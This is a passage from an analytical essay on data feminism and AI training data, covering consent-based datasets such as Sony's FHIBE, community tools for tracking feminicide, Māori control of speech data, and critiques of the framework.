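Documentation takes the least work of these measures. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and several other researchers proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one a manufacturer supplies with an electronic component. The dataset's makers answer a standard list of questions, such as why they made it, how they collected the data and what people should use it for. The answers help developers choose between datasets but don't change the data. Developers could have learned from an honest datasheet that some of the original ImageNet's labels were insults, but those labels would have stayed in the dataset.

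In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) argue that dataset makers should also borrow from archivists, who have long had to decide which records of human life to keep. An archive starts with a mission statement about the people or subjects it exists to record, and its staff then look for material that fits, whereas a scraper takes whatever is online. The maker of an image dataset might, for example, commit to collecting pictures of women in various occupations and invite other people to keep adding to the collection.

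At the Hoover Archives in Stanford, staff work from a mission statement and a more detailed policy on where to look and what to leave out. Archivists then judge whether a collection is authentic, rare and likely to matter to later generations. Finally, someone goes through it by folder or document and may discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archives record these decisions and describe what they keep. With similar records for LAION-5B, researchers could have seen which pictures the caption filter rejected instead of having to work out the filter's effects from another dataset.

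Archivists also have a reason to follow their own rules. Most do the job full time, and they can lose their membership in archivists' associations if they breach the profession's code of ethics. People who scrape data for a model seldom face a similar penalty.

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that all this takes money and time. They suggest that institutions share the cost through consortia, as libraries do. But library consortia have drawn complaints about bureaucracy and unequal power among members, and technology companies may not want to share data they profit from. Jo and Gebru also argue by analogy and offer no experiment to show that archival methods lead to fairer models. The history of archives gives some reason for caution, since until the 1960s they mostly kept the records of governments and elites, and a clear mission statement doesn't help people whom the mission leaves out.

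### Asking and paying the people in the pictures

In November 2025 Sony's AI research company released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. It had sought consent from everyone shown. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the dataset in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*.

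The participants signed a consent form, based on European data protection law, that explained how others would use their pictures and personal information. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible. Sony told its contractors to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Participants stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess them from the pictures. Sony used a generative model to paint over bystanders, and staff checked the results by hand.

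About 45 percent of the pictures in FHIBE come from Africa and 41 percent from Asia and Oceania. In COCO, an older dataset that many researchers use, about 3 percent come from Africa. Still, only 0.3 percent of FHIBE's pictures come from low-income countries, and participants had to pass a short English test to show they could understand the forms. The test protected informed consent, but it also kept out people who could have consented in another language.

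FHIBE is a benchmark, not a training set, so it needs accurate labels and enough people in each group to reveal differences between groups. Training requires enough varied pictures for a model to learn from, and an image generator would learn very little from ten thousand.

Researchers have already used FHIBE to test CLIP, the model behind LAION's caption filter. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", which supports the suspicion that it treats a man as the default person. But even in FHIBE, half of the 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone have nine pictures or fewer.

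Xiang and colleagues also found that face verification models, which decide whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she", and traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model handle different hairstyles better instead of collecting more faces from people already under too much surveillance. That would only partly ease the paradox of exposure, because the improved model would also be better at identifying women for the police. FHIBE's terms forbid users to identify the people in the dataset, but they can't control what a company does with a model after testing it.

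Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and kept just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years.

Many of the rejected pictures had problems with consent. Sony excluded 5,855 because of faulty consent or copyright forms and 3,848 because the people who sent them in might not have been the people shown. Contractors paid more for hard-to-find participants, such as older people, which may have encouraged fraud. Staff searched for 400 randomly chosen participants from those who remained, found 14 of them online, and removed their pictures. At that rate, about 3.5 percent of the participants they did not search for would also look suspicious.

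FHIBE's pictures are also less varied than scraped ones, with people usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks, so a good score may overstate how reliable a model would be in ordinary use.

### Has anyone trained an image generator this way?

At 10.75 dollars a picture, a dataset the size of LAION-5B would cost about 63 billion dollars, but a generator may not need that many pictures. CommonCanvas, an open image generator from 2023, was trained on about 70 million Creative Commons-licensed pictures, with captions written by another model. People who compared the results rated the quality of its best version about as highly as that of Stable Diffusion 2, but the comparison did not cover who appeared in the pictures. As with IBM's Diversity in Faces, permission came from the copyright holders, not from the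 people shown.

One million pictures collected on Sony's terms would cost about 11 million dollars, and seventy million would cost about 750 million. A large company could therefore afford to fine-tune an image generator on pictures of people who had agreed to it, but the main round of training would be very expensive unless the price fell. Xiang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to collect data ethically at the scale that training requires.

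Adobe says it trained Firefly, its commercial image generator, on pictures from its own stock library and on openly licensed and out-of-copyright ones. Stock agencies usually require a signed release from anyone recognisable, which is closer to consent than scraping is, although many of those people signed before image generators existed. Firefly produced a wide range of people in the DivBench test, but this may have little to do with the licensed data, since Adobe could also have rewritten prompts or tuned the model.

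These generators were trained with permission from individuals or copyright holders. The community-run projects below involve text and speech, so they don't show what a generator would produce if trained on pictures that a community chose and controlled.

### Software for counting killings of women

Counterdata are data that communities or activists collect because an institution has failed to. One of the largest efforts concerns feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many Latin American activists prefer this word to "femicide" because it also points to the state's part in letting the killings continue. Official figures are often missing or wrong, so activists search the news for cases and copy the details into spreadsheets. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* reports that researchers found more than 180 initiatives worldwide that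 produce data on gender-related violence.

D'Ignazio and other researchers set out to build software for these activists. They interviewed ten groups in the Americas, then worked most closely with two. According to MIT's *On Data Science and a Quest for Justice*, an interview with D'Ignazio, the researchers imagined a program that would find cases, verify them and enter them in a database, but the activists did not want full automation.

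Klein and D'Ignazio give two reasons: the activists thought that no single definition of feminicide would fit every place, and they saw reading about each woman as a way to honour her and keep her from being forgotten. The emotional burden was part of the work, but a developer focused only on efficiency would have tried to remove it.

The researchers built two tools that leave the decisions to activists. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article. The other sends email alerts and is described by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues in *News as Data for Activists*. Each day the system searches several news services, one of which covers more than 60,000 sources, for a group's chosen keywords and region. A classifier then estimates how likely each article is to be relevant and normally discards those that score below 0.75. Other software groups articles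 about the same killing, so that activists don't have to read repeated accounts of one death. The group then decides what to record.

The researchers trained an English and a Spanish classifier on about 400 labelled articles each. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports 81 percent accuracy and 93 percent recall (the share of relevant articles that a classifier catches) on 74 articles not used in training. The model therefore got about 14 articles wrong, and at least nine of those errors were false alarms. False alarms are the less serious mistake here, because an activist can ignore an irrelevant article but can't record a case she never hears about.

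The tool also saved time in practice. Women Count USA records killings of women across the United States. About 15,000 articles a day matched its search, and the classifier let through less than 1 percent of them. The group's founder, Dawn Wilcox, reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen. By the time Bhargava and colleagues wrote, 26 groups had set up alerts.

### Who the software served badly

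The alerts worked much less well for groups that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. In 2021 seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks and rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the tools had made that week's work easier. These are the average scores that Dogan reports:

| What the group tracked | Average score |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
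| Black women killed in incidents involving police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (the other groups) | 3.86 |

Each of the three low scores comes from a single group, so the exact numbers mean little, but the groups all said they sometimes received either no articles or far too many irrelevant ones.

Dogan suggests that too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women. Bhargava and colleagues add that news reports often leave out a victim's race, and that some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish through Facebook, text messages or PDF files, which the software could not read. Crenshaw found a similar pattern in the courts, where protection for women in general did not reach Black women. The tool's failure occurred even though activists had helped design it, and Dogan concludes that participatory methods "cannot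 fully mitigate" such failures.

The researchers then built separate models with these groups. To find killings of women by police, for example, one model picks out articles about police violence and another separates feminicides from the rest. Bhargava and colleagues say the new models returned a much higher share of relevant articles, but give no figures. Because the models search news articles, they cannot find deaths that the news never reported.

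The activists had a say in the tool's design, but the researchers run its servers. When one of the news services failed in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months, and many people stopped using them. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who should own and govern the tool in the long run. The project has nevertheless grown. Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that gave it an honorary mention, describes later work with five Brazilian groups and a Swahili model begun with a group in Kenya.

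### Letting annotators change the labels

Members of the same team have also tried to change how people label data. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which activists, journalists and researchers labelled good practices and bad ones, such as blaming the victim, in news reports of feminicide. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part. Unlike ImageNet's workers, who could only say whether a picture fitted a category someone else had chosen, these participants could change the categories. For example, they added one for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility.

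However, they often disagreed. Some media organisations name victims to honour them, while some Aboriginal groups in Australia consider it deeply disrespectful to name the dead. Translation also caused problems. The English example "passionate outburst" became "crimen pasional", a phrase with a long history of excusing men who kill women.

The organisers gave up on a single list for everybody and held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, most of them from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a working agreement good enough for a particular purpose and place. The English speakers, who came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree.

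Participants in these two workshops received 60 dollars, or 100 if they led a discussion. Twenty-eight people then labelled articles at home for 40 to 190 dollars each. They averaged 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total, counting repeats. Some payments arrived late because the universities had no good way to pay people in so many countries. The researchers set the rates for home labelling without consulting participants because they didn't want to burden them with a decision that was largely fixed by budgets and payment rules. The study gives a candid account of the process, but it doesn't compare the participants' labels with those of ordinary crowdworkers, so we don't know whether the participants' labels would produce a better model.

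Caroline Sinders, an artist and researcher, had earlier made slow collection part of a dataset's purpose. In *Feminist Data Set*, which she began in 2017, members of the public meet in workshops to gather and discuss feminist texts for training a chatbot. Sinders asks at each stage, from collection to labelling to design, whether the work is feminist. She also designed a labelling tool that calculates whether the pay for a task amounts to a living wage. The project demonstrates well the questions a dataset maker could ask, but it doesn't test whether asking them improves a model.

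### Why participation may not be enough

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that companies may use participation to make an unjust project look acceptable, which they call "participation-washing". They point out that huge numbers of people already participate in machine learning without being asked. Photographers, web designers and crowdworkers contributed to ImageNet, and anyone who solves an online puzzle to prove she is human may be labelling pictures. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work" and say people should be able to refuse it or be paid for it.

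They contrast it with short consultations, whose organisers may ignore what they hear, and with long partnerships that aim at justice. Even a sincere consultation may do little for the people consulted. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology at lower cost. The products improved, but the method did not necessarily benefit the workers who took part and was unlikely to give them more power.

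The feminicide project avoids much of this criticism, because activists already wanted the data and changed what the researchers built. It does less to answer another of Sloane and colleagues' arguments, that participation conflicts with scale. A company makes money by taking a product to new places without paying for fresh consultation in each one, so the first participants' contributions become less relevant as the product spreads. In the workshops, agreement became harder as the participants' circumstances became more varied, which supports this argument. An image generator is an extreme case because it draws every kind of person for users all over the world, and no workshop could include them all.

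Sloane and colleagues go further, saying it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine learning products under capitalism. The evidence here doesn't settle that, because universities and non-profits ran most of these projects. It does suggest that participation works best when a tool has a narrow purpose and a definite group of users.

### Māori control of speech data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further than the feminicide project by keeping its data under community control. Five iwi (tribes) collectively own the organisation, according to RNZ, the country's public radio broadcaster. The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, reports that Te Hiku has an archive of around 1,000 hours of Māori speech spanning more than 30 years, trains its models only on material given with full consent, and lets contributors keep ownership of their recordings.

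The archive was not enough, so Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* says more than 2,500 people signed up and supplied over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. NVIDIA has an interest in promoting the story because Te Hiku uses its software, but the figures suggest people will contribute quickly to a project they trust.

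The resulting speech recognition model is 92 percent accurate for Māori and 82 percent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to an article on the website of Telkom University (2026) in Indonesia. These results show that a community can build a working model without giving up control of its data, although the figures alone can't show whether a model trained on scraped recordings would do better or worse.

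Te Hiku's licence forbids anyone to use its tools for discrimination or surveillance. It addresses the risk of surveillance more directly than FHIBE's terms because it covers the model as well as the recordings. But a licence binds only those who accept it, and it can't stop a company from scraping Māori speech elsewhere. The same article describes a stricter approach by the researcher Te Taka Keegan, who does not plan to release a synthetic Māori voice publicly and is discussing with three iwi how they could become its guardians.

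Community control suits a language better than photographs of people in general. Māori speakers have tribes and elders who can speak for them, although those representatives may disagree. The people in a scraped image dataset may have nothing in common except that someone put their picture online, so it is unclear who could act as their guardian.

### Saying no

Some feminists argue that certain datasets should not exist. In 2019 Marika Cifor and nine other scholars published the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, which pairs each refusal of a harmful data practice with a commitment to a better one. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a review of the field, treats refusal as part of data feminism. Klein and D'Ignazio cite the manifesto when they advise people to ask, before starting a project, whether a technical solution is appropriate at all.

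Refusing to be included in a dataset can do harm. Jo and Gebru give the example of software that checks photographs for skin cancer, which needs pictures of many skin types to work for everyone. If people with dark skin stayed out of the data, the software might miss their cancers. But the same variety in a face recognition dataset could help a government single out a minority. A general rule for or against inclusion would therefore be wrong in one of these cases, so people need to know what the data are for before they can decide whether to be included.

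They also need a way to enforce their decision. The feminicide activists could turn down full automation because the researchers depended on their knowledge, and Te Hiku can withhold recordings because it holds them. A person whose photograph is on a public web page has no such leverage, because a scraper can copy it without asking her.

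## What are the main objections to data feminism?

Critics say that data feminism is too American, hard to apply, vague about money, too easy for companies to adopt, hard to test and careless about biological sex. Most of these objections are to the framework, so the dataset audits can be valid even if the critics are right. Someone who rejects feminism can still count how many captions a filter passes in each language. An audit can be wrong, for instance if its software mislabels faces, but feminist theory can neither cause nor fix that kind of error. The framework also makes claims about why datasets are skewed, who tends to miss the skews and what anyone should do about them.

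### Is it just good research practice?

In the review *Data Feminism, by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren F. Klein*, Rottenberg (2020) praises the book as timely but writes that many of its arguments are "not particularly new". Feminists had challenged scientific claims to neutrality for decades. Three years before the book came out, *Feminist Data Studies* (Leurs, 2017) had already called for data research based on feminist and postcolonial studies of science.

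In *2024 Collaborative Book Review* (Cole, Fritzell and colleagues, 2024), an interview with D'Ignazio and Klein, Klein said many readers asked why their book had "feminism" in its title when it only described good research practices. She answered that they had learned those practices from feminism and wanted to give it credit, partly because people think feminists only complain.

That is a fair reason for the name, but it implies that a researcher can adopt the practices without the theory. Some of the practices also have other sources, such as archivists' rules and the datasheets that come with electronic components. The political aim is harder to separate from feminism. Someone who carefully documents a face dataset for a surveillance company is following good research practice but ignoring the principle of challenging power.

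The term "data feminism" now covers more than D'Ignazio and Klein's book. *Utopian and Dystopian Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Big Data* (2023) applies it to 44 scholarly texts that take a feminist approach to big data, so an objection to the book may not apply to everyone who uses the term.

### Is it too Western?

Zhasmina Tacheva objects in *Taking a critical look at the critical turn in data science* (2022) that a Western feminist lens limits which problems researchers notice and therefore which solutions they consider. She proposes a transnational feminist data science that pays particular attention to women of colour and to people outside the West.

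The objection matters in practice because audits use categories drawn from a particular social context. Software that sorts faces into "white", "Black" and "Asian" can't show whether a dataset leaves out lower-caste Indians. It also can't tell Bangladeshis from Indians, a difference that participants in Qadri and colleagues' study noticed immediately.

D'Ignazio and Klein deliberately focused the book on the United States, mentioning projects elsewhere and leaving others to extend the work. Klein told Cole and colleagues that she and D'Ignazio had considered drawing examples from every part of the world in proportion, but decided that this was impractical and that they were not the right people to do it. In the book's introduction, D'Ignazio and Klein describe themselves as straight, white, middle-class women based in the United States, and say they can't speak about racism from experience.

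They also set numerical targets for whom they would cite, and a research assistant, Isabel Carter, audited the result. Shukla (2020), in *Book Review*, reports that nearly two-thirds of the citations are to women or non-binary people and a third to people of colour. People of colour lead nearly half of the projects in the book, and almost every chapter includes a project from the Global South.

The published book missed its authors' targets by more than the first draft had. D'Ignazio partly blames the public review of the draft, in which academics kept recommending well-known scholars whom she and Klein had deliberately left out. She says readers suggested the French philosopher Michel Foucault "at least 50 times". She also has doubts about the method, because it treats each author as the representative of a group. But she says that without the count, they would not have known they had fallen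 short.

The citation audit is a weak reply to Tacheva. Counting citations measures who is present in the book, much as counting faces measures who is present in a dataset, but her objection is about the ideas that organise the book. A project from Kenya or Mexico can appear in every chapter and still only illustrate a principle that two Americans derived from American theory.

D'Ignazio's later work is a better reply. The activists who helped design the feminicide software, many of them Latin American, persuaded the researchers not to automate it fully, so their influence went beyond being cited. Klein and D'Ignazio have since also drawn on Latin American feminist theory. They credit the region's "green wave" movement for abortion rights with linking gender to labour and economic demands, and suggest that feminists in the United States could learn from it. The reply is only partial, since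 most of this work concerns the Americas and most of the 2024 paper's examples of corporate power come from the United States.

*Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence* (Schelenz, 2025) gives some idea of how well American theory applies outside the US. Schelenz asks what US Black feminism can contribute to criticism of AI. She cites *Data Feminism* only in passing, but the book relies on many of the same writers. She argues that these writers' method works across borders because systems of power everywhere set up a norm and treat some people as deviations from it.

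Schelenz tests this on her own earlier research, in which Afghan refugee women in Germany tried a prototype chatbot meant to help them settle. The women were afraid of getting lost and missing appointments at the immigration office, and racism could make them reluctant to ask strangers for directions. A structural analysis explains why the same app would matter less to a well-off traveller. But language and religion also shaped what the women needed. They wanted spoken communication because many technologies use English and the Latin alphabet. Privacy was also a high priority, since Afghan women are often expected not to share photographs or their real names online.

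Schelenz concludes that Black feminist work has paid too little attention to language, religion and wealth. Language and religion both matter for image datasets. Language accounted for the largest gap that Hong and colleagues found in caption filtering. Women who avoid posting photographs for religious reasons will be scarce in any scraped dataset, and collecting more pictures of them would go against their wishes. An auditor who checked only race and gender could miss both problems. The method can be adapted to a new place, but someone who knows the place has to identify which divisions matter there.

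### Is it a manifesto or a guide?

Stella Fritzell, one of the scholars who interviewed the authors, reviewed the book favourably but called it a manifesto, not a textbook or a guidebook. She doubts that busy data scientists or community organisers will read it, and expects its main readers to be librarians and digital humanities scholars.

Fritzell finds the chapter on emotion and embodiment especially hard to apply. One example, a performance at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, used speech and movement to show how few women artists are in the collection. She points out that a blind visitor would have missed the movement and might not have been able to tell the performers' genders by ear. Most of the chapter's other examples present data only visually, even when they put it on clothing.

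By contrast, *Data Stories for/from All* (2022) calls the book "a step-by-step guide", but it describes a guide to asking better questions, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Shukla similarly writes that the book offers frameworks for thought, not all the answers. She also mentions a social media post that questioned whether the book could convince a sceptic, and she thinks it is mainly for people who are already feminists.

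In LaTeX Ninja's *Why the Digital Humanities Haven’t Embraced Data Feminism* (2026), Sarah Lang argued that six years after *Data Feminism* was published, her field had cited and taught the book but seldom used it. She suspects this is partly because people think it applies only to projects about women, a misunderstanding that American Scientist (2021) had tried to prevent by telling readers not to "let the title fool you". The other cause she suspects is an "implementation gap". The principles are clear and memorable but broad, and turning them into research decisions takes time and a knowledge of feminist theory that many project teams lack.

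Lang wants a toolkit to help researchers document how they created their data, account for what is missing from their sources and make power visible in charts. In *Beyond Data Feminism* (2026), she and Elena Suárez Cronauer propose ways to apply the principles in the humanities. Her account of the gap is an informed impression of one field, and she doesn't count how many projects have used the principles.

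Researchers and public bodies have taken up Klein and D'Ignazio's principles, and the feminicide tools show that a team can build working software with them. A toolkit would probably help most with context and labour, where a team can follow a form or calculate a living wage. It would help less when the principles conflict.

The principles also set no standard for success. They don't specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or who can stop a release. A company could therefore consult a few communities, credit its labellers and call its dataset feminist, and nobody could use the principles alone to prove it wrong. A dataset maker who wants to be held to the principles has to choose thresholds and publish them before seeing the results.

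### Does it underrate economic power?

Only organisations with a great deal of money can train a large image generator. A critic could therefore argue that money matters more than other forms of power, because it determines who makes the decisions that the other principles address. On this view, a more diverse team at the same company would still build what the investors want.

The book did discuss economics. Its second chapter examines a redlining map of Detroit, titled "Residential Security Map", which marked neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as poor risks for mortgages. D'Ignazio and Klein argue that the map protected a way of building wealth, home ownership, that was open only to white people, and that many data-driven "solutions" still work in a similar way. A later passage, which Fritzell quotes, presents most of the book's chapters as ways of resisting global capitalism.

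In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio nevertheless conceded that they had only touched on corporate interests, and they made economic power central to their first principle. They now use the idea of racial capitalism, associated with the political theorist Cedric Robinson, which holds that profit has depended on racial hierarchy from the start. They add that capitalism depends on gender hierarchy too, through wage gaps, property laws and debt.

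Their proposed remedies changed accordingly to include regulation, trade unions and shared control of data. One of their examples is the Worker Info Exchange, which pools data from ride-hailing drivers so they can ask questions about the companies they work for. Another is the 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and actors, which won limits on using AI to revise scripts and imitate performers.

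Schelenz thinks even attention to class is not enough, because class analysis tends to describe the burdens of poor workers and overlook the systems that let owners accumulate wealth. She also describes how money limits the critics' own work, since grants last only a few years, universities reward frequent publication, and funders offer little or nothing for community members who take part. She suggests worker-owned technology cooperatives and small local projects, but acknowledges that most research and design takes place under commercial pressure.

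The 2024 paper largely answers the charge of neglect, but it leaves open how much the profit motive explains. Academics built ImageNet, and LAION is a non-profit, although technology companies helped to sponsor it. Both still produced datasets with insulting or hateful text, mainly because they collected material cheaply and at great scale. Money better explains who can pay for consent, and perhaps why developers stopped disclosing what they train on. A feminist could still do much to reform the data without replacing capitalism.

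### Can inclusion make harmful systems look acceptable?

In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) argues that companies use the language of inclusion to admit that their technology does harm while keeping the power to build more of it. She doesn't discuss *Data Feminism* in the main text, but her argument applies to anyone who responds to a skewed dataset by asking for a more representative one.

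Hoffmann borrows part of the argument from Cynthia Enloe's work on militarization, the process by which a society comes to depend on military values and regard them as normal. She thinks something similar happens with data. A company admits its product failed some group and promises to do better. The public then discusses how to improve the product and stops asking whether anyone should build it. The company remains in charge of the solution, wins praise for it and often gains more data about the people it now includes.

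Hoffmann's examples include low-paid workers who secretly photographed homeless people and students to diversify a face recognition dataset. She also discusses the dating app Tinder, which added more gender options after reports that other users were harassing transgender people. She objects that the new options left trans users to manage their own safety and did nothing about the hostility they faced. The options also gave the company finer categories, which can be valuable for advertising.

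D'Ignazio and Klein agree with much of this. In their book, they thank Hoffmann for comments on the draft. They prefer "oppression" to "bias" for similar reasons and warn that being counted can be dangerous. In their 2024 paper, they add that collecting more data can do demonstrable harm.

D'Ignazio and Klein differ from Hoffmann on how readily to refuse data or AI. D'Ignazio told Cole and colleagues that she and Klein did not want a "full-on refusal" of either, and aimed to remake practices that were hurting people. Hoffmann puts more weight on refusal, abolition and outright prohibition. D'Ignazio and Klein leave room for all of these, but a dataset maker can't tell from their principles when to choose them.

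Hoffmann describes her selection of corporate and academic documents as open-ended and provocative, not complete. The documents illustrate a pattern well but can't show how common it is, or that promises of inclusion weaken opposition. While she was revising her article, IBM, whose diverse face dataset is one of her examples, gave up face recognition. This complicates her argument, because promising inclusion had not made withdrawal impossible. But IBM withdrew only after mass protests, which fits her view that outside pressure matters more than corporate ethics.

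Hoffmann acknowledges that better controls can reduce harm to individuals, but she gives too little weight to what people lose when a system they can't avoid works badly for them. Her warning is most useful when people can realistically refuse a system, and a developer can heed it by asking the people affected whether they want the system before asking them for pictures.

### Can anyone test its claims about knowledge?

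The privilege hazard can explain too much. If a team of privileged men misses a problem, the hazard accounts for it, but if they find the problem, a defender can say that they had educated themselves. An idea that fits both results doesn't predict either one, so the hazard needs to be stated more precisely.

Data feminism holds that it matters who builds a system. A modest version of this claim is that people are more likely to overlook harms they don't experience. Joy Buolamwini's case supports it, since she began testing face analysis software after it failed on her own face. A stronger version is that a more diverse team will build a fairer system. ImageNet counts against that as a general rule, because a woman led the project and its labels for people still included offensive terms.

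*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested something close to the stronger version. About 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and reminders about bias. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions, and the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

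The experiment is evidence against expecting an individual to write a fairer program because of who she is, and some evidence for combining perspectives, as the principle of pluralism recommends. It doesn't settle the modest version, because the researchers gave the engineers their task, and the privilege hazard is largely about which problems people think to look for. A direct test would have several teams audit the same dataset and compare the faults they reported.

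Klein and D'Ignazio also claim that people from dominant groups have warned about hypothetical future dangers of AI, while women, queer people and people of colour with equal expertise have drawn attention to present harms. They give examples on each side, but examples can't establish a pattern. To test the claim, someone would have to sample researchers, record what they warn about and allow for differences in their fields and jobs.

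The idea of the privilege hazard draws on standpoint theory, a family of views in feminist philosophy. According to these views, social position affects what people can know, and people in marginalized positions can have an advantage on some questions. D'Ignazio and Klein take their idea of multiple perspectives partly from Sandra Harding, a leading standpoint theorist.

One standard difficulty is the "bias paradox", named by the philosopher Louise Antony. If every view is partial, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can prefer the perspectives of marginalised people or criticise a view for being biased. Another difficulty is that members of a group differ. Schelenz cites Jennifer Nash's complaint that intersectional theory can portray Black women as wholly oppressed and overlook the advantages some of them have. For example, Black women in computing face discrimination but are often better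 educated and better paid than the people their systems affect.

Alison Wylie answers both points in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She argues that a defensible standpoint theory does not assume that social groups have fixed essences or that belonging to one automatically gives someone better knowledge. People develop a standpoint by thinking critically about their situation, and whether it helps them depends on the question. A domestic worker may know things about her employers that they would rather hide, but her position won't help her answer questions about chemistry. Schelenz quotes Heidi Mirza, who similarly writes that experience is not a justification in itself but "an interpretation of the social world that needs explaining".

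This version of the theory withstands the objections, but it makes a more limited claim. It gives researchers a good reason to ask affected people where to look for problems, which is how the feminicide researchers learned that their alerts served Black and Indigenous groups badly. It also leaves the findings open to checking. It doesn't justify always ranking local and experiential knowledge above other kinds.

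A note in D'Ignazio and Klein's *Data Feminism* refers to the racism encoded in demands for "proof", and cites Candice Lanius's essay *Your Demand for Statistical Proof is Racist*. A reader could reasonably worry that treating requests for evidence as suspect protects the framework from correction. The best defence is that some people can be asked for more proof than others. The NASA chart that won Christine Darden her promotion is an example, if managers would have taken a white man's word without one. Shukla reads the book as a warning against making marginalised people carry the whole burden of proof.

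The defence is a good argument against double standards, but general claims still need evidence. The audits of ImageNet and LAION persuaded people largely because they provided it. The same standard of proof should apply to everyone, including a company that says its product is fair.

The framework may also make people trust good data less. Klein told Cole and colleagues about presenting the book to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shortly after the first Covid vaccines came out. The staff were angry because they had worked hard to get the public to believe their figures, and the two presenters were advising them to explain that data are always a matter of interpretation. Klein thought the complaint was valid and had no good answer at the time.

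She has since suggested that people should ask who collected, analysed and communicated the data. For vaccines, the answer is trained epidemiologists, who deserve more trust than an anonymous post. That answer works in this case, but it fits poorly with a book that warns against deferring to credentialed experts in powerful institutions. A safer answer is that the vaccine figures came from trials whose methods other people could check. Questions about a dataset's origins should lead to a judgement of its quality, and sometimes the data will prove to be good.

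Fritzell raises a related concern about emotion. She accepts that charts are never wholly neutral, but thinks that a designer who aims for one particular feeling treats everyone in the audience as if they were alike. She worries most about journalism, where she thinks it is essential to try to be neutral, and says the book hardly addresses the problem. D'Ignazio argued in the interview that quoting "both sides" has helped extremists look respectable. She is right that some disputes don't have two equally good sides, but a journalist still has to work out which ones.

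### Does it weaken data on women's bodies?

Some critics fear that treating sex as a social construct will make it harder to study women's health and safety. The issue has been prominent in Britain, where the sociologist Alice Sullivan led a government-commissioned review of data on sex and gender, published in March 2025. She found that public bodies recorded sex inconsistently and often confused it with gender identity. She recommended that they record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. Her review was about British research and statistics, not D'Ignazio and Klein's book.

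One of the book's own examples, car safety, is a good argument for recording sex. Engineers long relied on crash-test dummies modelled on men. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that women wearing seat belts had 47 percent higher odds of severe injury than men wearing them in comparable crashes. Nobody could have calculated that figure if the crash records had left out sex.

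Klein and D'Ignazio deny that sex and gender are fixed properties while discussing AI systems that claim to detect them. Their statement doesn't imply that bodies are all alike or that researchers should stop recording differences. But they word it more broadly than they need to, since they could reject such systems without taking a position on what sex is.

Combining sex and gender identity in one question affects some statistics much more than others. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 women, 20 of whom are trans women. Leaving those 20 out would barely change the group's averages. But if records of a crime rarely committed by women included only 100 female offenders, and 20 of them were trans women, a researcher who couldn't identify those 20 might misread a trend. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why Sullivan's concern about mixed categories is reasonable.

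Asking about sex at birth and gender separately would solve the accuracy problem but compromise privacy, because anyone who sees both answers can tell who is trans. This is another case of the paradox of exposure, so officials have reason to ask only when they need the information and to restrict who can see it. Recording sex at birth by default is easier to defend in a cancer registry than on a library membership form.

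The most useful information to record also depends on the purpose. A cervical screening service needs to know who has a cervix. A car designer needs height, weight, pelvis shape and seating position, for which sex is a convenient but rough substitute. Researchers studying street harassment need to know how strangers see a person. D'Ignazio and Klein's advice to question categories could improve data on women's bodies, as long as researchers replace vague categories with more precise ones instead of dropping them.

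The dispute has little bearing on image datasets, because audits of pictures count perceived gender, not sex at birth.

Other critics think feminists rely too much on categories such as race and gender. Fritzell says the book's chapter on classification is limited by its overwhelming focus on binary sex and gender. Schelenz discusses Jasbir Puar's more radical argument that the categories of intersectional theory are products of colonial rule, so using them can strengthen what feminists want to dismantle. Brittney Cooper replies that American law grants rights to people it recognises, and that it is too risky for Black women to give up a category on which their legal protection depends.

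Cooper's reply is persuasive for audits. Without the existing categories, Buolamwini would have had no error rates to report, and much less to say when she testified to Congress about racial and gender bias in face recognition. Puar's argument is more relevant after an audit, when a company may copy the auditor's rough labels into a product and apply them to people who never chose them.
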